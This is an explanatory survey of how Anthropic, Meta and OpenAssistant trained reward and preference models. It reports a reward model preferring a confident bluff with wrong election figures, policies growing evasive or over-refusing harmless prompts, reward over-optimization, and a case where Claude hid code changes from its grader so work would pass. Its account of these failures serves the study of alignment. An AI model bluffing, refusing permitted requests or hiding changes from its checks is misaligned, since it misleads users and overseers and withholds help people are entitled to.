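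To test its preference models without relying on crowdworkers, Anthropic used its HHH evaluation, 221 pairs of replies that its researchers had written and ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The 52-billion-parameter model picked the better reply 86% of the time. Google researchers had reported an average human score of 75% on the same questions.

The few pairs on which the model was confidently wrong were all failures of honesty. In the worst one, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The better reply apologises for not knowing and suggests a web search. The other claims to have looked the subject up and gives a fluent account of the Electoral College, with 270 electors and 250 votes needed to win (the real numbers are 538 and 270). The preference model scored this reply far higher. The example is somewhat unfair because people wrote both replies, whereas the crowdworkers'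 comparisons contained only replies written by models. But a policy that bluffs well could earn a high reward in the same way, and the crowdworkers' preference for dead links suggests that their labels would not have discouraged it much.

Bai and colleagues also checked calibration, meaning whether the gap between two scores correctly predicts how often people prefer the higher-scoring reply. If one reply scores one point higher than another, people should prefer it 73% of the time. A one-point gap equals about 174 points on the Elo scale used in chess ($400/\ln 10 \approx 174$), and Anthropic used this figure to convert between its scores and the Elo ratings it calculated from crowdworkers' choices. Preference models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, so people preferred the higher-scoring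 reply a little more often than the gap implied.

Preference model scores that are well calibrated on test data may not stay calibrated after RLHF. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare successive versions of a policy, and the improvement was much smaller than the preference model had predicted. Much of the discrepancy arose because the predictions used existing dialogues to which the policy added one reply, whereas in the live comparisons the policies had also written the earlier turns. Another possible reason is that preferences may not add up the way scores do. If people prefer A to B 88% of the time, a gap of 2 points, and B to C equally often, the scores imply that they prefer A to C 98% of the time, but the actual rate may differ.

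### Helpfulness against harmlessness

A preference model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did far worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. Scoring below chance means each model had learned something systematically wrong for the other data. In a red-teaming conversation, the user asks for something harmful, so the more helpful reply is often the more harmful one. A model that has learned to reward caution will tend to give low scores to full answers to ordinary questions.

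Bai and colleagues found that a single preference model could learn both helpfulness and harmlessness from a mixture of the data, even though the two goals conflict. They suggest that the model may in effect first classify the conversation by type and then apply the matching standard. Larger models were better at learning both. When the researchers multiplied the weight of the harmlessness loss by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest. Meta later dealt with the same conflict by training two separate reward models.

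A preference model that does well on both test sets can still produce a lopsided policy. Early in the project, many of Anthropic's policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. These policies earned rewards on red-teaming prompts near the top of the range that the preference model had seen in training, while their rewards on helpfulness prompts were still ordinary. Refusing a harmful request is much easier to learn than being helpful, and it earns nearly the full reward.

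Anthropic's method of collecting data made this worse. Workers always chose the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from it, so the later turns contained few examples of a good response to a harmful request. The comparisons taught the model what to avoid, but not how to explain an objection or talk someone out of a bad idea, a skill Bai and colleagues call "hostage negotiation". They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in RLHF, and they advised others to have workers choose the better reply instead. When they had tried this themselves, some workers were confused about having to provoke bad behaviour while rewarding good behaviour.

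### One dataset, two preference models

Bai and colleagues used two preference models to detect when a policy starts to exploit errors in its reward. Having people judge the policy's answers throughout training would be ideal but more expensive. They split the comparisons from the first two tranches in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained a policy with PPO against one, the train model, and used the other, the test model, to score the same policy as it changed. Because the policy never trains against the test model, a gain that appears only in the train model's scores is probably not a real improvement.

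The train and test models' scores rose together at first, then diverged after about 150,000 training samples, with the train model scoring the policy higher. That number isn't a general limit, because it depends on the training settings. In these runs, replies were limited to 32 tokens. The KL penalty was also very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001 compared with 0.02 for InstructGPT, so it did little to keep the policy close to its starting point.

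The test can only detect errors that the two preference models don't share. They had the same architecture and pretraining, and their labels came from the same crowdworkers. If workers in both halves of the data liked dead links, both models would reward dead links, and the curves would stay together while the policy learned to invent them. The point where the curves diverge is therefore better read as the latest point at which over-optimization could have begun. The gold reward model that Gao and colleagues used a few months later avoids this problem because its scores are correct by definition, but using it means giving up real human labels.

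Larger preference models were more robust. When Bai and colleagues trained each policy against a preference model of its own size, the smaller policies eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model. This doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's finding that a 6-billion-parameter reward model was large enough, because OpenAI compared finished policies, while Anthropic studied what happens as a policy keeps training against the preference model.

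The same experiments revealed a regularity that Gao and colleagues also built on. For much of training, the preference model's score rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. Suppose training has moved the policy a small distance $\delta$. The KL divergence is zero at the start and can't be negative, so it grows like $\delta^2$. The reward grows like $\delta$, because nobody had optimized the starting policy for reward and there is no reason for it to sit at a peak. Hence

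$$\text{gain in reward} \propto \delta \propto \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

To counter over-optimization, Anthropic kept collecting data from its newest policies and retraining the preference model on it, which produced the third tranche. In a controlled experiment, it trained one policy against a preference model built on 44,000 base comparisons and another against a preference model built on 44,000 comparisons drawn equally from all three tranches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the fresher data helped even though the total amount was the same.

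### Harmlessness labels from a written constitution

In December 2022 Anthropic replaced the human harmlessness labels. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives four reasons. The researchers wanted to study how AI systems could help people supervise other AI systems. They wanted a less evasive assistant, because crowdworkers had made the earlier one evasive by rewarding evasive answers to harmful requests. They wanted the goals of training to be easier to see. Even when a developer publishes tens of thousands of labels, nobody can work out the overall goals by reading them, but people can read a short list of written principles, which the paper calls a constitution. Finally, they wanted to be able to change the goals without collecting new human labels.

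The method starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. The assistant answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of 16 principles, and rewrites it. After several rounds, Anthropic fine-tunes a pretrained language model on the rewritten answers. The resulting model writes two answers to each of 182,831 red-teaming prompts. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts, and a language model wrote the rest.

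A second language model, the feedback model, replaces the crowdworker. It receives the conversation, a principle drawn at random from another set of 16, and the two answers as options (A) and (B). One principle is to choose the answer that is less harmful and more like what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The researchers take the probabilities the model gives to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next piece of text and rescale them to add up to 1.

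These probabilities become the training targets. A crowdworker's choice says only that A is better, but the feedback model can say that A is better with probability $p$. The Bradley-Terry loss extends naturally to this case:

$$\text{loss} = -p \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-p) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

The loss is lowest when $r_A - r_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the feedback model gives A. If $p$ is 0.8, the preference model should score A about 1.4 points higher than B. With an all-or-nothing label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no gap is optimal. In Anthropic's experiments, the probabilities worked much better than all-or-nothing labels.

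Bai and colleagues also tried using the helpful assistant as the feedback model and having it reason in writing before it chose. On a test of 438 comparisons, written reasoning made large models noticeably more accurate, and nearly as good as a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. But the reasoning usually ended with a clear choice, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore forced every probability into the range from 0.4 to 0.6, which limits the ideal gap between the preference model's scores for two responses to about 0.4. Because nearly all labels fall at one end or the other of that range, the preference model learns which response is better but almost nothing about how much better.

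People still supplied all the helpfulness labels. The final preference model trained on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 machine-made ones for harmlessness, so the machine supplied about 57% of the total. People also wrote the principles and the worked examples that showed the feedback model what to do. (Later projects went further, and used GPT-4's ratings to judge the general quality of answers.)

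Crowdworkers judged the resulting policies less harmful than those trained on human labels, at the same level of helpfulness. The policies were also almost never evasive. This is good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that a model's labels are better than people's. In the new comparisons, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The people who produced the older harmlessness labels had no such instruction. The experiment therefore changed both the labeller and the standard, and human labellers working to the new standard might have done as well.

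Training on AI feedback also led to over-optimization. Policies trained for too long became preachy or added stock reassurances to their answers. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy firmly rejected the idea, then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Anthropic rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. With human labels, the same change would have required new instructions and another round of labelling.

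### What Anthropic released

Anthropic released its human comparisons, now known as HH-RLHF, but not the weights of its preference models. It released the helpfulness data with the April 2022 paper and the harmlessness data later. The entry *Anthropic HH-RLHF* in the Government of India's national catalogue of AI datasets lists both kinds under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Anthropic also published its instructions to crowdworkers, the HHH evaluation, and the principles and example prompts for Constitutional AI.

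Bai and colleagues argued that developers should keep alignment data separate from commercial data so that they could share it. The harm that language models can do may be a reason to withhold them, they wrote, but "it seems that no such argument can be made for alignment data".

In the harmlessness half of the data, the "chosen" reply in a red-teaming pair is only the less harmful of the two, and sometimes both are harmful. A preference model can learn from such a pair, but a policy fine-tuned to imitate the chosen replies would learn some harmful ones.

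### Current Claude models

Anthropic continued to use Constitutional AI when training its commercial models with reinforcement learning. For Claude 3, released in 2024, it drew principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and added a principle on respect for disability rights.

Human feedback was still central in 2025. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), the great majority of Claude 4's alignment training was ordinary RLHF on chat data, with no tool use. The paper examines why Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in tests where they acted as agents, using tools to carry out tasks. One hypothesis was that faulty rewards had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, but Anthropic concluded that it came mostly from the pretrained model and that later training had failed to remove it. The rewards were probably missing rather than wrong, because the training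 didn't cover the situations where the problem appeared. HH-RLHF has the same limit, since it consists entirely of conversations.

The 2026 documents describe the training in broader terms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for two models released that June, lists public internet text, public and private datasets and synthetic data among the sources. According to Anthropic's (2026) Transparency Hub summaries, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each went through "substantial post-training" to align their behaviour with the values in Claude's constitution. The training data for Sonnet and Haiku may include user feedback.

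The summaries' descriptions of training don't mention a reward model or a preference model. It's unclear from them whether Anthropic still trains a separate network to score answers, how many of the labels come from people, or how the constitution becomes a reward. Automated graders do play a part, according to the summaries. During some training exercises, Anthropic saw Claude hide code changes from the system grading its work so that the work would pass. In a later test, Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5 the records of such sessions and asked it to summarize the work, and the model mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time.

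## Meta's reward models for Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2, the family of language models it released in July 2023. One scored helpfulness and the other safety. Meta trained both on a mixture of public data and 1.4 million comparisons it had collected itself. It used their scores to select answers for fine-tuning, and later as the reward in PPO. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta replaced PPO with DPO and used its reward model only to select and filter training data. Meta released the language models from both projects for download, but not the reward models.

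### Why Llama 2 had two reward models

For Llama 2, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Anthropic had trained a single preference model on helpfulness and harmlessness data together, even though the two often conflict. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) suggest that separate models have easier tasks, because a single model has to learn both which response is better and whether the prompt is an ordinary request or an attempt to provoke something harmful. Meta could also give its annotators separate instructions for each kind of comparison. Detailed bomb-making instructions, for example, might count as helpful, but they break the safety guidelines.

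Both reward models started from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would have the same knowledge as the policy. Suppose the policy writes one answer with a correct but obscure date and another with an invented date. A reward model without knowledge of the fact has no basis for identifying the correct date, and may score the invented one higher because the sentence reads better. Training the policy on such scores would encourage it to make things up. Starting from the same weights reduces this risk, except for facts missing from both models.

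Meta trained reward models in several sizes. Larger models were more accurate when trained on the same amount of data, and accuracy was still rising when Meta stopped collecting labels.

### Collecting 1.4 million comparisons

Annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses and picked the better one. OpenAI's labellers had ranked up to nine responses per prompt, but Meta used only two because it wanted as many different prompts as possible. The responses came from different variants of the model, sampled with different amounts of randomness. Annotators also rated the strength of their preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better/unsure".

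In the safety comparisons, annotators recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of pairs, only the preferred response was safe; in 47%, both were safe; and in 35%, both were unsafe. Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

Meta collected the labels in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, for a total of 1,418,091. Like Anthropic, Meta kept switching to its newest chat models to write the responses. As the chat models improved, annotators found fewer clear winners and more near ties.

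Meta also had about 1.5 million public comparisons. More than a million came from Stack Exchange, and the rest included Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and OpenAI's summary comparisons. Meta first used this data to train reward models while it collected its own labels. It later kept the public data in the mix because doing so caused no measurable harm and might make the reward models harder to exploit.

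The two reward models learned from different mixtures:

- The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus equal parts sampled from Meta's safety comparisons and the public datasets.
- The safety model trained on all of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, which made up 90% of its mixture. The other 10% was helpfulness data from Meta and public sources. This small share was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe.

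As at OpenAI and Anthropic, training lasted a single epoch, because longer training led to overfitting.

### A margin for clear preferences

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss treats a slight preference and a strong one alike. To use the strength ratings, Touvron and colleagues subtracted a margin $m$ from the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

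Meta tried two sets of margins. The small set ran from 1 for "significantly better" through 2/3 and 1/3 to 0 for near ties, and the large set was 3, 2, 1 and 0. If an annotator marked the chosen response "significantly better" and the reward model scores it one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 without a margin, 0.69 with the small margin and 2.13 with the large one. A loss of 0.69 is what the model would get without a margin if it scored both responses equally. With a margin, the model therefore has to score clearly different responses further apart to get the same loss.

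The effect on accuracy was small. These figures are for the helpfulness model on Meta's helpfulness test set:

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

One drawback of the margin was that it pushed scores towards two extremes, and the large margin did so more strongly. Touvron and colleagues note that this could matter for PPO, which can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed. A margin also weakens the link between scores and probabilities, because a one-point gap no longer means that 73% of labellers would prefer the higher-scoring response.

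Meta added a term to the safety model's loss to train it to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. This term had a much larger effect than the margin. With a cut-off of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of unsafe responses that the model caught rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, while its accuracy on comparisons rose by less than a percentage point.

### Accuracy on clear cases and near ties

The strength ratings also let Meta report accuracy separately for easy and hard pairs:

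| Reward model | Test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety | Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

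Both models do little better than guessing on near ties, even on their own test sets. People also agree with each other less on these pairs, so much of this error may be unavoidable. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clear cases matters most for improving the policy. That is reasonable if the errors on near ties are random, because choosing the slightly worse of two similar answers does little harm. But if the reward model consistently favours a stylistic habit, the policy can learn it, as OpenAI's models later did when they picked up a habit of mentioning goblins.

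The safety model's overall accuracy was 64.5%, but most of its test pairs didn't test whether it could tell safe responses from unsafe ones. When exactly one response was safe, it picked the right one 94.3% of the time, compared with 56.9% when both were safe and 59.9% when both were unsafe. Weighting these figures by how common each kind of pair was in the safety data gives almost exactly the overall accuracy.

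The table only partly supports using two models. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model beats the safety model by 7 points. On safety comparisons, the safety model leads by less than 2 points, because Meta also trained the helpfulness model on safety data. The table doesn't show how much Meta gained from using two models, because it doesn't compare them with one model trained on a balanced mixture of the data.

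Meta tested three outside models on the same test sets. Two of them, SteamSHP-XL and the OpenAssistant model, were publicly available reward models. The third was GPT-4, which Meta asked to choose the better of two responses.

| Judge | Meta's helpfulness test set | Meta's safety test set |
|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8% | 43.8% |
| OpenAssistant | 53.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4 | 58.6% | 58.1% |
| Meta's safety model | 56.2% | 64.5% |
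| Meta's helpfulness model | 63.2% | 62.8% |

These tests favour Meta's models. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing, so the test labels came from the same annotation effort and followed the same guidelines as the training labels. The responses also came from the same family of chat models. The outside judges hadn't been trained on this data, and GPT-4's prompt didn't include Meta's guidelines. The results show that Meta's models were best at predicting the choices of Meta's annotators, which is what Meta needed, but not that they were better judges in general.

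On Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset from SteamSHP's own developers, Meta's helpfulness model scored 80.0% and SteamSHP 75.7%. But Meta's training mixture included public data from this dataset, so it wasn't a neutral test either.

### Joining the two scores

PPO needs a single reward, so Meta had to combine the helpfulness and safety scores. It first tagged the prompts in its dataset that might lead to unsafe responses. For a response with safety score $s$ and helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, the combined score $R$ is

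$$R = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the prompt is flagged or } s < 0.15 \\ h & \text{in all other cases} \end{cases}$$

Some invented scores show how the rule works:

| Prompt flagged? | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 (helpfulness) |
| No | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 (safety) |
| No | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.95 (helpfulness) |
| Yes | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 (safety) |

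The second and third responses have nearly the same scores but receive very different rewards because they fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. Flagging a prompt can change the reward just as much. In an example from Touvron and colleagues, a full explanation of how to set up a Ponzi scheme scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Under the rule, it would earn 0.21 if the prompt was flagged and 0.98 if not.

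At a cut-off of 0.15, the safety model had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on Meta's safety test set. This means that 89% of the responses scoring below the cut-off were unsafe, and that 55% of all unsafe responses scored below it. The cut-off alone would miss the other 45%, which is why the flags are needed. About 44% of the responses in the safety data were unsafe. Unsafe responses are rare on everyday prompts, so a larger share of the responses below the cut-off would probably be false alarms there.

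Before PPO, Meta converted the combined scores back to an unbounded scale with the logit function, $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$, which turns 0.95 into 2.9 and 0.10 into −2.2. It then standardized the results to make training more stable and keep the rewards in proportion to the KL penalty.

The rule leaves helpfulness out of the reward for flagged prompts, so a safe but useless refusal can receive a high reward. Touvron and colleagues found that Llama 2-Chat became more cautious as they added safety data, even on harmless prompts that contained a sensitive word, such as one about a dessert called "sex in a pan". They didn't test whether the rule contributed to this.

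DeepMind had also used separate reward models for Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes a preference model and a rule model, both fine-tuned from DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. The preference model was trained on raters' choices among several replies. The rule model takes a conversation and one of 23 written rules, such as a ban on threats, and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke the rule. It was trained on conversations in which raters had tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule. To choose among eight candidate replies, DeepMind multiplied a rescaled preference score by the geometric mean of the probabilities that Sparrow had kept each rule. For reinforcement learning, it put the preference score and the average rule score on a common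 scale and added them. With both methods, a high preference score can make up for a broken rule. If one of the 23 rules has a 0.01 probability of being kept and the rest have a probability of 1, the geometric mean is still 0.82. In Meta's method, a safety score as low as 0.01 replaces the helpfulness score.

### Rejection sampling, then PPO

Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat with RLHF. For the first four, it used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning, drawing samples from the latest policy and scoring them with its best reward model at the time. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated these samples, and Meta trained the smaller models on the selected answers.

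Meta trained the third version only on samples from the second, and it got worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data.

For the last version, Meta ran PPO starting from the model produced by rejection sampling. Rejection sampling generates many answers per prompt for a whole dataset before updating the policy, while PPO generates one answer per prompt and updates the policy after every batch. PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations. At about 330 seconds per iteration for the largest model, that is 18 to 37 hours. The KL penalty coefficient was 0.01 for the two smaller sizes and 0.005 for the larger ones, between the values that Anthropic and OpenAI had used.

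To check for over-optimization, Touvron and colleagues also scored the policies with a more general reward model trained on public datasets, and its scores did not diverge from those of the main reward models. Anthropic had done a similar check using two halves of its own data. Meta's general model had the advantage of being trained on labels collected by other groups, but the main reward models had also trained on public data, so they could still share errors with it. In another test, three annotators rated each answer from 1 to 7, and the reward models' average scores rose with the ratings.

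Meta's reward models still overrated Meta's own policy. They scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety from its third version on. With GPT-4 as the judge, the final version's lead was smaller, though it still won more than 60% of the time. Human evaluators, using a different set of prompts, preferred the 70-billion-parameter model in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, which leaves 32.5% for ChatGPT. Their prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks.

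### What Llama 3 changed

Meta simplified much of this for Llama 3, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, describes a reward model covering different capabilities. This time Meta started from the pretrained checkpoint instead of a chat model, and dropped the margin from the loss because the margin's benefit had shrunk as the amount of data grew.

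Annotators still compared two responses from different models and rated the strength of their preference on a four-level scale. For some prompts, they then improved the chosen response by editing it themselves or giving the model feedback to revise it. The edited response ranked above the chosen one, which ranked above the rejected one. This extra step adds a response better than both originals to the reward model's training data and yields three pairs per prompt instead of one.

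For Llama 3, Meta trained only on pairs in which annotators had rated the chosen response "significantly better" or "better", and discarded the rest. This is understandable, since even a Llama 2 reward model trained on over a million comparisons could barely predict the labels on near ties. But near ties become more common as a policy improves, so Meta had to pay for more and more labels that it then discarded. It asked annotators for harder prompts as Llama 3 improved, which may have kept some of the differences between responses clear.

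About 82% of the comparisons were general English, 7% were coding, 6% reasoning and tool use, and 5% multilingual. During training, Meta put each prompt and all its responses, in random order, into a single row instead of giving each response its own row. This only approximates scoring every response separately, but it was faster and just as accurate in Meta's tests.

Meta used the reward model mainly for rejection sampling, usually with 10 to 30 answers per prompt from its best available policy. The top-scoring answers went into the supervised fine-tuning data, alongside synthetic data and a small amount of material written or selected by people. Meta then trained the policy further with DPO and repeated the process six times, collecting new labels in each round.

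DPO trained the model directly on human comparisons, mostly the latest ones, so this step did not use the reward model's scores. Meta had also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computation for large models and gave better results, especially on instruction-following tests. The RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, a set of course slides, describes Llama 3 as "No online RL — the RM only filters".

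This use tolerates reward model errors better than PPO does, because people can inspect or clean the selected answers before training. In early rounds, Meta found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in the data and reduced them with simple rules. A bias in the reward model can still carry over from round to round, since each new policy learns from the reward model's selection of the previous policy's answers.

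Meta skipped rejection sampling for tool use, where it brought no gains on benchmarks. For languages other than English, Meta checked that each answer was in the right language and script before using the reward model to choose among the answers.

### Scores as a data filter

Most of Llama 3's fine-tuning data came from models, so Meta used two measures of quality to remove bad examples. An example passed the first if its reward model score was in the top quarter. It passed the second if Llama 3 itself gave it the highest rating, on a three-point scale for general English or a two-point scale for code.

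The two measures often disagreed, partly because the reward model's cut-off always passed a quarter of the data, while Llama 3's could pass any share. The measures may also have assessed different qualities, since the reward model predicts which answer annotators would prefer, while the Llama 3 ratings covered accuracy, instruction following and tone. Meta doesn't say which measure was right more often.

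Meta kept every example that passed either test, and found that this gave the best recall on an internal test set. That result is not very informative, because combining the tests this way can never find fewer good examples than using one alone. The combined filter also accepts every bad example that passes either test, and Meta doesn't report how many there were.

Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 check coding answers for correctness and style, and kept only those that passed both checks. At first this made the trained model worse on benchmarks, because the filter removed a disproportionate number of hard problems. Meta solved this by revising some of the answers to the hardest problems until they passed.

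For mathematics, Meta trained two more kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model judges a complete solution, while a stepwise reward model judges each step. The stepwise model can catch solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, for example when two mistakes cancel out. A policy fine-tuned on such solutions would learn the faulty steps. Meta used both kinds of model to remove solutions with incorrect steps. For the hardest problems, it also used the stepwise scores to guide a search that builds solutions step by step and spends more effort on the promising ones.

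### What Meta released, and what came next

Meta didn't release the reward models or preference data for either Llama 2 or Llama 3. With Llama 2, it released pretrained and chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, for research and commercial use. With Llama 3, it released pretrained and fine-tuned models with up to 405 billion parameters, along with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe.

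Meta has described its later training much more briefly. Its announcement of the Llama 4 models, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), describes light supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta kept supervised fine-tuning light because it had found that this stage and DPO can limit the model's exploration during reinforcement learning, which lowers its accuracy, especially in reasoning, coding and mathematics.

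Most of the detail is about how Meta chose prompts. It used Llama models as judges to identify easy examples, and removed more than half of its supervised data for Llama 4 Maverick and 95% for the much larger Behemoth. During reinforcement learning, it continued to filter out prompts that were too easy for the policy. For Behemoth, it also dropped prompts with zero advantage, where the policy's attempts did no better or worse than expected and so gave it nothing to learn from. Meta doesn't say in the announcement what produced the rewards, or whether it trained a reward model.

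In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the release was a move away from open weights, and Meta disclosed neither the training data nor the methods in full. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a reward for correct answers with a penalty for long reasoning. Under this reward, on some tests, including a mathematics competition, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its reasoning again and improved further.

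A reward for correctness suits mathematics and code, where a program can often check the result. Meta doesn't explain in the announcement how it judges correctness or what it rewards when a question has no single right answer. It also doesn't specify whether the more than 1,000 physicians who helped curate training data on health wrote answers, compared them or set the grading criteria.

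## OpenAssistant's reward models

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project started in late 2022 to build an open assistant like ChatGPT. It ran under LAION, a non-profit that publishes open AI datasets. More than 13,500 people wrote prompts, answered them and ranked each other's answers. Unlike OpenAI with InstructGPT or Meta with Llama, the project released both its preference data and the weights of its reward models, all in 2023. The models are weak by current standards, but researchers still use them because they are small, free and well known.

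### What the volunteers produced

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages. The messages form conversation trees, each with a prompt at the root and replies branching from it. Of the 66,497 trees, 52,159 consist of a single prompt that had not yet been answered, and 10,968 are complete and average 8.4 messages each.

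OpenAssistant trained its reward models on volunteers' rankings of several replies to the same message. Volunteers also gave 461,292 quality ratings for properties such as creativity, politeness and helpfulness, but the reward models were not trained on these.

OpenAssistant's volunteers were unpaid, but they earned points and places on a leaderboard. A reply earned more points if other people ranked it highly. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which listed the users with the most reports and down-votes.

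### One tree, from prompt to merged ranking

Each OpenAssistant conversation tree starts with a volunteer's prompt, such as a question about how to remove limescale from a kettle. Several other volunteers check that the prompt is suitable. If it passes, more volunteers write replies in the role of the assistant, and others check those replies for spam and rule-breaking. Another group sees the replies side by side and ranks them by dragging them into order. Someone then writes a follow-up question under a reply, and the process repeats one level down. The project changed its settings over time, but the paper lists targets of nine messages per tree and three rankings of each set of replies.

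Under the guidelines, rankers were to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and not judge replies by length. They were to rank a reply that admitted not knowing the answer below a correct reply but above a wrong one. Anthropic's crowdworkers had no such rule, and Anthropic's preference model sometimes scored a bluff above an admission of not knowing.

Rankers often disagreed, so the project merged their rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule from 1987 also known as ranked pairs. It counts how many people preferred each reply to each other reply, then accepts these results one at a time, strongest first, and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. Suppose seven people rank three replies:

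- Three people choose A, then B, then C.
- Two people choose B, then C, then A.
- Two people choose C, then A, then B.

A beats B by five votes to two, and B beats C by the same margin, but C beats A by four to three. These majorities form a cycle, so no order satisfies all of them. The method accepts A over B and B over C, then skips C over A, which has the weakest support, so the merged ranking is A, B, C.

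Kilcher and colleagues then trained on every pair from the merged ranking, with the same loss that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Merging reduces the influence of any one person's quirks, whereas most of OpenAI's pairs were each judged by only one contractor. But merging discards the vote counts, so training treats a reply that won by five to two the same as one that won by seven to nothing. Training on the individual rankings would have preserved this information. For a five-to-two split, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the scores differ by $\log(5/2) \approx 0.9$, while for a unanimous vote, a wider gap gives a lower loss.

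### Who the volunteers were

The volunteers came from around the world, but of the 226 who answered an early survey, 201 were men and 10 were women. The project had advertised the survey on its Discord server, so the most active members were probably overrepresented. A small number of very active users also produced a large share of the data, as had happened at Anthropic.

English and Spanish dominate the dataset, which covers 35 languages. The project grew out of the English-speaking open-source community, and well-known figures in Spanish machine learning later publicised it. The dataset has far less material for learning what speakers of most of the other languages prefer.

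### Ranking replies that people wrote

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had people judge answers sampled from language models, usually including recent versions of the policy they were training. OpenAssistant's volunteers mostly ranked replies written by other volunteers. This makes the dataset useful for supervised fine-tuning, because the highest-ranked replies are human demonstrations of good answers, but it is a drawback for training a reward model, which is used to score a policy's output.

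Volunteers' replies usually vary more in presentation than a language model's answers do. One volunteer writes a careful explanation with headings, and another writes a single line with two typos. The guidelines told rankers to penalise poor formatting and missing capitals, so a reward model can rank many of these pairs correctly from presentation alone. But a model that relied on presentation would have little basis for choosing among sixteen answers from the same policy. Those answers are likely to be equally tidy, and the important differences may be errors such as a wrong date or an invented source.

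The data also contains few examples of mistakes typical of language models, such as fluent fabrication or repeating a sentence in slightly different words. If volunteers rarely wrote such replies, there were few to rank low, and a policy could drift towards them without losing reward. A KL penalty protects less than usual here because it keeps the policy near its starting point, whose answers may already differ from the replies used to train the reward model. Supervised fine-tuning on the volunteers' replies narrows this gap by teaching the policy to imitate them before PPO begins.

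The dataset isn't entirely human-written. It includes 8,576 messages labelled as synthetic, and some volunteers pasted in answers from ChatGPT. The project banned people it caught doing this and searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", but Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some ChatGPT text probably remains.

### Two groups of released reward models

OpenAssistant released small reward models in early 2023 and larger ones that spring. People often confuse the two sets, but only the larger models were trained on rankings by the project's volunteers.

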